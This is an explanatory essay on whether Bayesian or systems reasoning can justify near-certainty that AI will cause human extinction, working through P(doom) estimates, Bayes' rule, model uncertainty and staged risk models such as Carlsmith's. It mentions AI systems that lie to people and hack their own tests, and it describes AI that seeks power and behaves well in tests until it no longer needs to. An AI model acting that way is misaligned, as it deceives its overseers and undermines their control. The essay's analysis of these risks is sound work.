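# Can reasoning about probabilities or about systems justify near-certainty of AI catastrophe?

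## What is the dispute about?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, with anything like present methods, every human being will die. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," they write, in a line quoted in Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Other critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the people who fear AI share no standard argument, and regard this book as the nearest thing to one.

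Someone could try to justify near-certainty of AI catastrophe by weighing evidence to estimate a probability, or by reasoning from how a system works to the state it must end in. Yudkowsky and Soares do both, as do many of the people who disagree with them.

The title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, which leaves open whether anybody will build superintelligence. The probability of the unconditional claim that everyone will die also has to allow for a ban, for engineers failing, and for better methods arriving in time. The reviewer for Reason confuses the two, saying Yudkowsky and Soares believe that research will inevitably produce superintelligence. But they campaign for an international treaty to halt that research, which would be pointless if they believed this. When an interviewer asked Soares in October 2026 whether humans might be gone in ten years, he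 put the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50 percent, according to Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*. A person could accept that figure and still be nearly sure of the title. With invented numbers, a 55 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within the decade, times a 98 percent chance that it then promptly kills everyone, is 54 percent.

### The numbers and what they measure

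A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment (loss of control over our future). Insiders used the term for years before it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, and later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

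Yudkowsky's number is far higher. The New York Times journalist who profiled him in September 2025 recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky gave a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. The Indian newspaper DT Next ran the article as *DoomsdAI*. At the opposite end, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put P(doom) below 0.01 percent in April 2024. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

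The table lists some of the estimates that specify an outcome. Paul Christiano, who appears in it twice, invented a widely used method for training AI on human feedback. His figures come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website.

| Who, and when | Credence | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15", founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, September 2026 | under 1% | human extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | his post on X |
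| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete | the book's website |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | as for his 20% | the book's website |
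| Nate Soares, October 2026 | over 50% | humans are no longer around | within ten years | Business Today |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, before September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the journalist | none given | DT Next |

Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Christiano's credence more than doubles when he moves from mass death to a ruined future. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in October 2026 that his was between 5 and 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom. Some people also count nuclear war and climate change as doom. Periods vary as much as definitions. King (2024) observed in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time in the indefinite future. Even the same number can refer to different disasters. NDTV reported in *Will AI End Humanity?* that more than 270 experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe within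 five years at 10 percent if nobody adds further safeguards, but by catastrophe they meant over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That is a much smaller disaster than the one Hubinger had in mind.

There is a subtler ambiguity about whose opinion the number expresses. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, gave a figure above 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent once he had allowed for the views of people who disagree with him. The book's website quotes only the higher one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, likewise reports 42.22 percent for its author's own reasoning and 17.42 percent all things considered. (The decimals are hard to take seriously. The gap between the two figures is worth having.)

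### Credence and Bayes' rule

Bayesian reasoning is a method for setting and revising credences, or degrees of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. The first is that credences must follow the rules of probability, so a person's credence in a claim and her credence in its opposite must add up to 1. Someone who is 75 percent sure of a claim and 30 percent sure of its opposite breaks this norm, and a bookmaker could sell her bets that guarantee a loss. By her own credences, she should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and collects $100 whatever happens. The second norm is that someone who receives new evidence should drop every possibility the evidence excludes and keep the ratios among her credences in the remaining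 ones unchanged.

Suppose a man looks out one morning and sees a wet street. In his town it rains on 20 nights in every 100. Rain leaves the street wet in the morning nine times in ten, or after 18 of those nights. On the 80 dry nights, a cleaning lorry leaves it wet one time in ten, or after 8 nights. The street is therefore wet after 26 nights in every 100, and it rained on 18 of those 26. So when he sees the wet street, his credence that it rained should rise from 20 percent to about 69 percent.

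Bayes' rule in odds form gets there in one step:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H))

The vertical bar means "given". The prior odds on rain were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, which is again a probability of 69 percent.

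A visitor at the same window might believe that it rains there one night in a hundred. She starts with odds of 1 to 99, applies the same factor of 9, and arrives at 9 to 99, or about 8 percent. Both people have done the arithmetic correctly. The rule determines how far evidence should move each of them, given the likelihoods, but not where they should start. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any consistent starting point, while objective Bayesians also want priors to be free of bias and have long argued about what that requires. The visitor can look up rainfall records, but there are no such records for the first superintelligence.

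Odds also show how far apart two high probabilities can be even when their percentages are almost the same. A credence of 95 percent, this report's threshold for near-certainty, is odds of 19 to 1. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is 199 to 1. Hinton once attributed 99.999 percent to him, but the book's website rejects the attribution because "five nines would constitute an insane degree of confidence". Five nines is odds of 99,999 to 1, so getting there from 99.5 percent would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 500.

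### Systems arguments

Someone making a systems argument infers an outcome from the structure of a system (its feedback, its selection pressures, what it optimises, the limits on controlling it) without giving a probability for each step. Yudkowsky and Soares give an everyday example in their introduction, in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* When an ice cube is dropped into a glass of hot water, nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but everybody can predict that the ice will melt, because almost every path the molecules could take ends with the ice melted.

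A simple energy calculation, which anyone can check, justifies confidence that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water. Melting a 20-gram cube at 0°C takes about 6,700 joules. A glass holding 250 grams of water at 80°C would release about 84,000 joules in cooling to 0°C, more than twelve times what is needed, so the ice melts however the water is stirred. A tablespoon of the same water would release only about 5,000 joules, so if it were poured over the cube, some of the ice would survive, leaving aside the warmth of the room. Whether hot water melts the whole cube therefore depends on the amount of water, which the slogan "hot water melts ice" leaves out. A systems argument can justify great confidence about an endpoint, but only if it has the relevant quantities right.

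Yudkowsky and Soares count human extinction by superhuman AI among the predictions they call "easy calls", chiefly because they expect methods that nobody fully understands to produce minds with their own aims and the power to pursue them. Quirk largely sympathises with their view but objects to the analogy with other easy calls, because it suggests the certainty of a natural law and he doubts that even Yudkowsky and Soares are quite that sure. They concede that easy calls can fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a plane crash in 1972 that anyone would have expected to kill her.

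### Likelihood, meaning and action

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it and that "we should obviously be cautious", as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was answering three separate questions: how likely catastrophe is, whether a number for it means anything, and what to do. Much of the dispute over P(doom) comes from people who answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

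Economists have long debated whether a number like the probability of AI catastrophe means anything. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can work out the chances from the symmetry of a die or from an insurer's records, from uncertainty, where the case is too singular for either method. Extinction by AI falls under uncertainty. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most forecasts officials see come from a tested method, that forecasts of AI extinction do not, and that expressing them as percentages hides the difference. A subjective Bayesian can accept all of this and keep the number, because a credence is a measure of how strongly someone believes something, and people have beliefs about singular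 events and sometimes have to act on them. But this defends the number only as a description of the speaker's belief, which gives a listener no reason to adopt it.

Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe in the usual way, either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by giving each forecast an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this method is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

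Yudkowsky dislikes P(doom) because a single number doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe from someone who thinks it can but won't, according to the book's website. The low estimate in the table also depends on what people will do, since 15 is below 1 percent because he expects people to keep finding ways to intervene. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, according to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

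What to do about AI risk depends less on the exact probability of catastrophe than one might expect. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does not know how worried he ought to be, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, over eight million lives. Quirk wants nobody to build superintelligence whether the chance of disaster is 10, 50 or 90 percent. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor make an objection that would hold even if the true risk were high: a government that imposes burdensome restrictions owes the public an explanation, and a probability estimate with no method behind it does not provide one.

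### Why there are not two camps

Whether someone is a Bayesian or a systems thinker does not reliably predict how likely they think AI catastrophe is. Yudkowsky, who makes the ice cube argument, also wrote a popular introduction to Bayes' theorem and founded LessWrong, a forum whose members try to reason by it. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and accepts the label "Yudkowskian", puts the probability of doom at 50 percent, as he explains in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (Shapira, 2026). Tetlock's best forecasters, who revise their probabilities in small steps as news arrives, have mostly put the probability of extinction from AI this century below 1 percent. Narayanan objects to P(doom) but advises a panel that collects experts' forecasts about AI.

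Individuals' estimates have also changed a lot. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his had gone from about 20 percent to above 80 in two years, according to the book's website. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* attributes most of its author's change to a fault he found in his method. He had been adjusting his estimate by "Bayes factors" (likelihood ratios) in a way he now considers completely wrong, which had shrunk his estimate of the risk more than tenfold.

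In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his blog, Scott Aaronson argues that AI systems that lie to people and hack their own tests should move any empirically minded person towards Yudkowsky's view, even someone who cannot accept all of it. Alex Turner, who came up through LessWrong and was until recently a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same systems but thinks technical work on AI safety is going better than expected. In Shapira's interview *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner puts the probability of doom at 25%, half of Shapira's estimate.

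## What would make a Bayesian 95 or 99 percent sure of catastrophe?

Bayes' rule allows a credence of 95 or 99 percent. Suppose a woman draws a coin from a box in which one coin in a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair, and she tosses it without looking at both sides. A head is twice as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, so each head doubles the odds that hers is two-headed. After 11 heads in a row she should be 95 percent sure that it is, and after 14 more than 99 percent. It would be a mistake for her to stop at 80 percent because 99 sounded arrogant.

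It is convenient to count evidence in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, the weight of a single head in the coin example. Likelihood ratios multiply, so bits add:

bits = log₂(likelihood ratio)

To go from 1 percent to 99 percent, a person's odds have to rise from 1:99 to 99:1. That takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801, which is about 13.3 bits. The required ratio varies a good deal with the starting probability.

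| Starting credence | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% | Likelihood ratio needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18,981 (14.2 bits) | 98,901 (16.6 bits) |
| 1% | 1,881 (10.9 bits) | 9,801 (13.3 bits) |
| 10% | 171 (7.4 bits) | 891 (9.8 bits) |
| 50% | 19 (4.2 bits) | 99 (6.6 bits) |

Part of the disagreement over near-certainty is about which row to start from. Someone who compares superintelligence with earlier inventions that frightened people will start near the top, while someone who asks how humans would fare beside a far more capable species may start at the bottom. Reaching 99 percent from there takes half as many bits of evidence as it does from 1 percent.

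An ordinary remark can supply more than thirteen bits of evidence. Suppose a stranger mentions that her birthday is 9 March, and that one person in a hundred lies about their birthday and picks a wrong date at random. Before she spoke, the chance that she was born on 9 March was 1 in 365. Afterwards it is 99 percent. Her remark had a likelihood ratio of about 36,000, or 15 bits, because she would almost never have named that date if it were false. Arguments about AI rarely provide such strong evidence, because clever people can produce plausible arguments for false conclusions. A plausible argument is therefore usually only somewhat more likely to turn up if its conclusion is true than if it is false.

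### Ten arguments or three

Someone without a decisive piece of evidence can still combine many weaker ones. If ten considerations are independent, and each is 2.5 times as likely to hold in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, their combined likelihood ratio is 2.5 to the tenth power, or about 9,537. That would raise a credence of 1 percent to just under 99 percent, since reaching 99 percent takes a ratio of 9,801.

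Independence has an exact meaning here. Among worlds heading for catastrophe, learning that one consideration holds must not change the probability that another does, and the same must be true among worlds that are safe. Where this fails, the likelihood ratio of the second consideration has to take the first as already known:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H)] × [P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not-H and E₁)]

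If E₂ more or less follows from E₁, the second factor is close to 1 and E₂ adds almost no evidence. For example, ten newspapers that print the same agency report count as one source, not ten.

Now suppose that each of the ten considerations is as strong as before when taken alone, but they overlap so much that together they provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. Their combined ratio is then 2.5 cubed, or about 15.6, which raises the starting credence of 1 percent to about 14 percent.

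Overlap of this kind is easy to miss in the AI case. People argue that a trained system will end up with goals nobody chose, that it will seek power as a means to almost any goal, and that it will behave well in tests until it no longer needs to. All three arguments assume that training will produce something that pursues goals consistently across situations. Someone who multiplies the arguments' likelihood ratios as if they were independent counts her confidence in that assumption three times, and if the assumption is wrong, she loses all three arguments.

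### Which arguments get heard

A man who tosses a fair coin a thousand times can truthfully report 14 heads and leave out the tails. His listener learns nothing about the coin, because he would have had 14 heads to report whether or not it was fair. Similarly, someone who has read ten arguments for catastrophe has to ask how many she would have read if there were no danger.

People who find the case for catastrophe convincing tend to take jobs in AI safety and write more about it, while people who find it weak mostly work on something else. There is also a little evidence that the view spreads socially. In *ricraz's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread kept by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, a commenter counted about a dozen people who had attended one college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full-time in AI safety. That was far more than from other colleges of the same university,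 and the commenter attributed it to social contagion. If that is right, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a dozen people who reached the same view separately.

Ngo himself complained in the thread that LessWrong produces compelling hypotheses but hardly any proven claims. He expected people who believed a hypothesis to keep building on it instead of asking why it might be wrong. He was talking mostly about subjects other than technical AI safety, but there is no obvious reason his complaint wouldn't apply to AI too.

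Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, so they are likely to publicise reassuring arguments whether or not their products are safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that people who model poorly understood risks tend to reach the answer they want, with a project's advocates finding it safe and protesters finding it dangerous. They recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate it, and that the two teams repeatedly criticise each other's work.

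Selection does not make an argument invalid, and a reader who can check every step of a proof need not care who published it or why. But few people can check the case for or against AI catastrophe that way, so they rely on how many arguments there are and how many intelligent people accept them, and selection distorts these numbers most.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and his co-authors were writing about a different weakness, which would remain even if nobody had filtered anything. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that her own argument is sound. With D for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a listener should use is

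P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose an argument would make AI catastrophe 99 percent likely if it were sound. A reader who is 80 percent sure that it is sound, and who would put catastrophe at 10 percent if it were not, should have a credence in catastrophe of 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81 percent. She would have to be about 95.5 percent sure that the argument is sound to reach 95 percent, and completely sure to reach 99 percent.

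The 10 percent matters a good deal, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. If the reader thought catastrophe would still be 50 percent likely after the argument failed, her credence would be 89 percent instead of 81. Ord and colleagues describe a case from physics in which an argument was flawed but its conclusion held. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had put the chance that it would make a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, the bound on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion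 per year.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. With two arguments, each 80 percent likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is only 4 percent, and the reader's credence rises from 81 to just over 95 percent. But if both share a premise that has a 10 percent chance of being false, her credence rises only to 89 percent. Someone who wants to defend near-certainty therefore gains more from finding a separate argument than from refining the one she has.

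*Probing the Improbable* is about very small risks. In its main example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The right estimate is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would barely change a middling estimate such as 10 percent. Ord and colleagues note that the effect is symmetric for probabilities near 100 percent, where doubt about the argument lowers the estimate. An argument that catastrophe is 99.5 percent likely is also an argument that survival is 0.5 percent likely, and a modest chance of error easily outweighs a number that small.

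Confidence in safety is just as vulnerable. Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 percent. Suppose he had an argument that would make catastrophe impossible if it were sound, and that he too would say 10 percent if it were not. He would have to be at least 99.9 percent sure of the argument, while a pessimist needs only 95.5 percent to reach near-certainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of particle physicists. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider when he spoke at an Oxford conference. Any plausible estimate of the chance of a mistake in deriving that figure would be far higher than the figure itself.

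Ord and colleagues gathered some error rates from science and medicine. Biomedical journals formally retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time when they give a drug, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. The reader in the example can accept at most a 4.5 percent chance of a flaw, which falls in the middle of this range. Many of these errors were harmless, though, and all were of a kind that checking could find.

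An argument about superintelligence is more exposed to errors that checking the calculations won't reveal. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave something out, or the calculation may be wrong. To be 95.5 percent sure that an argument has none of these faults, one must be about 98.5 percent sure that it avoids each. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay generates heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb knew the relevant physics but neglected what lithium-7 would do in the explosion, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the main concern with arguments about it is an error like Kelvin's,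 in the background theory.

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, already discount speculative conclusions for this reason. *Effective Altruism's Implicit Epistemology* describes how this lets them accept that their reasoning, if correct, would require drastic action, while admitting that they are not confident in it.

People are rightly much more than 99 percent sure of many things, even though every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's own observation that nobody could run a lottery without getting probabilities below one in a million right. A lottery company can have that confidence because it understands its machine completely and has watched it through many draws. High confidence is reasonable where people have had the chance to find their mistakes, so someone who is nearly certain about superintelligence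 has to explain what has given them that chance.

### How often near-certain experts are wrong

The best-known study of how accurate experts are when they are nearly certain is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically asked them for the probability of each of three possible futures, in which some quantity stayed the same, went up or went down. About 15 percent of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not.

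Applying these rates mechanically to AI would cut every near-certain forecast of catastrophe to about 75 percent and raise every flat denial to about 15 percent. The two sides would then be much closer together than they are now.

Tetlock measured how often political experts were wrong, and his failure rate does not have to hold in other fields. Astronomers who say that an eclipse is certain are not wrong a quarter of the time. The rate applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe only to the extent that they resemble political forecasts more than eclipse forecasts. The unconditional forecast does look political, since it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" leaves out some of those choices and is closer to a claim about engineering, though nobody has done that engineering yet. Tetlock's experts also had some advantages. They were forecasting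 a few years ahead, in a world of elections and wars much like earlier ones, and they regularly found out that they had been wrong. Forecasters of extinction have had no such feedback on the outcome itself, which is a reason to expect them to do worse.

A good record on other questions would not easily earn a forecaster an exemption either. Suppose she has made 20 forecasts at 99 percent and all of them came true. The chance of such a run is 82 percent if she is right 99 times in 100, and 36 percent if she is right 95 times in 100, so her record favours the higher accuracy by a ratio of only 2.3. She would need about 73 successes in a row to reach a ratio of 20, and even then her skill might not extend to superintelligence.

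### Is 90 percent bolder than 10?

Some people on LessWrong argue that putting P(doom) at 90 percent is no bolder than putting it at 10 percent, although the first is often called extreme and the second moderate. They reason that the prior probability of any given technology killing everybody is tiny, so a person who has reached 10 percent has already accepted most of the evidence needed to reach 90 percent.

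If the starting point is 1 in 10,000, reaching 10 percent takes more evidence than going from 10 to 90 percent. The first step takes a likelihood ratio of 1,111, or 10.1 bits, and the second takes a ratio of 81, or 6.3 bits. If the starting point is 1 in 100, the first step takes only 3.5 bits, while the second still takes 6.3. The two steps are equal when the starting point is about 1 in 730. Nobody can measure the base rate that precisely, or even say which inventions to count. And however small the base rate is, the argument shows only that someone at 10 percent has already moved far from it. She still needs another 6.3 bits of new evidence to reach 90 percent, because she has already counted the evidence that got her to 10.

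Forecasts of 90 percent and 10 percent for catastrophe are equally bold in one respect. The logarithmic scoring rule penalises a forecaster more heavily the less probability she gave to what happened, so a forecast of 90 percent followed by survival receives the same penalty as a forecast of 10 percent followed by catastrophe.

Ngo thinks that 90 percent is much the stronger prediction. In a post that begins "Some opinions about AI and epistemology", ricraz asks readers to picture themselves as a collection of subagents, each of which understands the world through a different discipline or style of reasoning. The one that thinks about AI from first principles may become very confident. The others should no more defer to it completely than a roomful of people should make their most confident expert dictator. An economics subagent might stay sceptical until somebody puts the case in a form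 that fits what it knows about economics, or offers evidence it can judge for itself, such as successful predictions made in advance. Most disciplines and most styles of reasoning do not predict doom, Ngo says, so giving all of them a hearing will lower P(doom). (He has a broader theory of models and degrees of truth behind this, but the point about 90 percent does not need it.)

Suppose there are ten subagents with equal votes. One is 99 percent sure of catastrophe and the other nine put it at 1 percent. Their average is about 11 percent, so one convinced subagent is enough for a P(doom) of roughly 10 percent. To bring the average to 89 percent, eight of the other nine would have to change their minds. This is the asymmetry Ngo has in mind. It does not show up in the count of bits, because that count treats a person as having a single body of evidence.

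A commenter objected that the same reasoning would push 10 percent down to 1, and eventually to zero. The objection is partly right. With a hundred subagents and only one convinced, the average is 2 percent, and it keeps falling towards 1 as more disciplines are added. The result also depends on how the subagents' estimates are combined. Averaging the logarithms of the ten subagents' odds, also a reasonable method, gives 2.5 percent, while the plain average gave 11. Ngo replied that he had been explaining why the symmetry argument fails, and had not meant to say what probability anyone should end up with.

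Another reader of the thread questioned whether most disciplines should count toward the average at all. Most make no predictions about humanity's long-run future, which is different from predicting survival. Most disciplines also don't predict sparks when someone puts metal in a microwave, and nobody treats that as evidence against sparks. If only three of the ten subagents know anything relevant, and one of those is the convinced one, their average is 34 percent.

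Ngo's subagents are in effect another version of the model-uncertainty formula. Giving the first-principles argument one of ten equal votes amounts to setting P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, at one tenth. Giving it one of three sets P(A) at one third. If the rest of what a person knows suggests a risk of only 1 percent, she has to set P(A) at about 96 percent to end at 95 percent. Ngo has given her a reason to explain why economics, history and everything else she knows should together get only the remaining 4 percent, though he has not shown that she is wrong to give them so little.

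## What do step-by-step probability models of AI catastrophe show?

The model-uncertainty formula treats the case for catastrophe as one argument that is either sound or not. Many people who put a number on catastrophe take the case apart instead. They split the outcome into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. This is a staged model, and it relies on the chain rule of probability:

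P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂)

The rule always holds, however many steps there are, so multiplying is not itself an error in a staged model. People disagree about which steps to include and what probability to give each one.

The best-known staged model of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that certain AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

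| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
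| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, apparently without publishing new figures for the individual premises. Changing one premise would have been enough, since doubling the 40 percent for premise 3 gives 10.3 percent.

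Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 post that turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, collects these estimates. The median reviewer's estimates imply a risk of about 9 percent, but the reviewers differed greatly, and a few were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question.

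The first two premises concern whether anyone builds the systems, which the claim "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" assumes. If both premises hold, Carlsmith's original figures give about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The comparison with Yudkowsky and Soares is rough because his systems need not be superintelligent. The conditional form therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between his estimate and theirs.

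### Five chances to avoid disaster

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog built a similar chain when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He sees five ways out. He gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he thinks it 70 percent likely that ordinary training will leave them aligned, meaning that their goals are compatible with human survival. If it doesn't, he gives more sophisticated alignment methods a 70 percent chance of working. If they fail too, he thinks it 60 percent likely that AI systems will cause some alarming near miss and that people will respond by shutting them down. And if nobody does, he gives a 20 percent chance that the AI will prove unable to defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is

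0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

or 2.6 percent. He means the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone or permanently disempower them at any time until the very distant future. He calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, and he still regards 2.6 percent as an appalling risk.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accusing the blogger of what Yudkowsky had named "the multiple stage fallacy" about ten years earlier. In the passage Harms quotes, Yudkowsky describes three mistakes. People do not raise the probabilities of later stages enough to account for the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook ways the same outcome could happen without every stage on the list. And they tend to pick middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look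 improbable.

The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the first three stages would have shown that Trump was much stronger than Silver supposed, so his chance at the fourth should have been well above 50 percent.

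Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge of fallacy, and said he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier ways out had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of believing a long story without multiplying the probabilities of its parts. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but doubts that Bentham's Bulldog conditioned as thoroughly as he intended to. The review appeals to "the outside view on each step", which here means general grounds for doubt, without regard to what happened at earlier steps.

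Harms gives an example of how multiplying probabilities can overstate the risk of doom. Someone splits the next hundred years into single years and guesses that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each one. Multiplying these gives a 37 percent chance of surviving the century, and so a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone. But people who had lived alongside superintelligence until 2092 would presumably have learned to do it safely, so their chance of surviving 2093 should be far better than 99 percent.

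The same mistake could have a large effect on the 2.6 percent. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and the blogger thinks the two equally likely. In the hard world, ordinary training fails to align the AI with probability 0.55, sophisticated methods fail with probability 0.55, and people fail to shut the systems down in time with probability 0.7. In the easy world the figures are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. Averaged over the two worlds, these are exactly the blogger's 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.036. But the probability that all three safeguards fail is

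½ × (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.7) + ½ × (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.106

With the 0.9 and the 0.8 included, the risk is 7.6 percent, almost three times his estimate. The risk is higher because each failure is evidence about which world people are in. If ordinary training fails, the probability of the hard world rises from 50 to 92 percent, and the chance that sophisticated methods also fail is 0.51 instead of 0.3. If those methods fail too, the chance that nobody shuts the systems down is 0.70 instead of 0.4.

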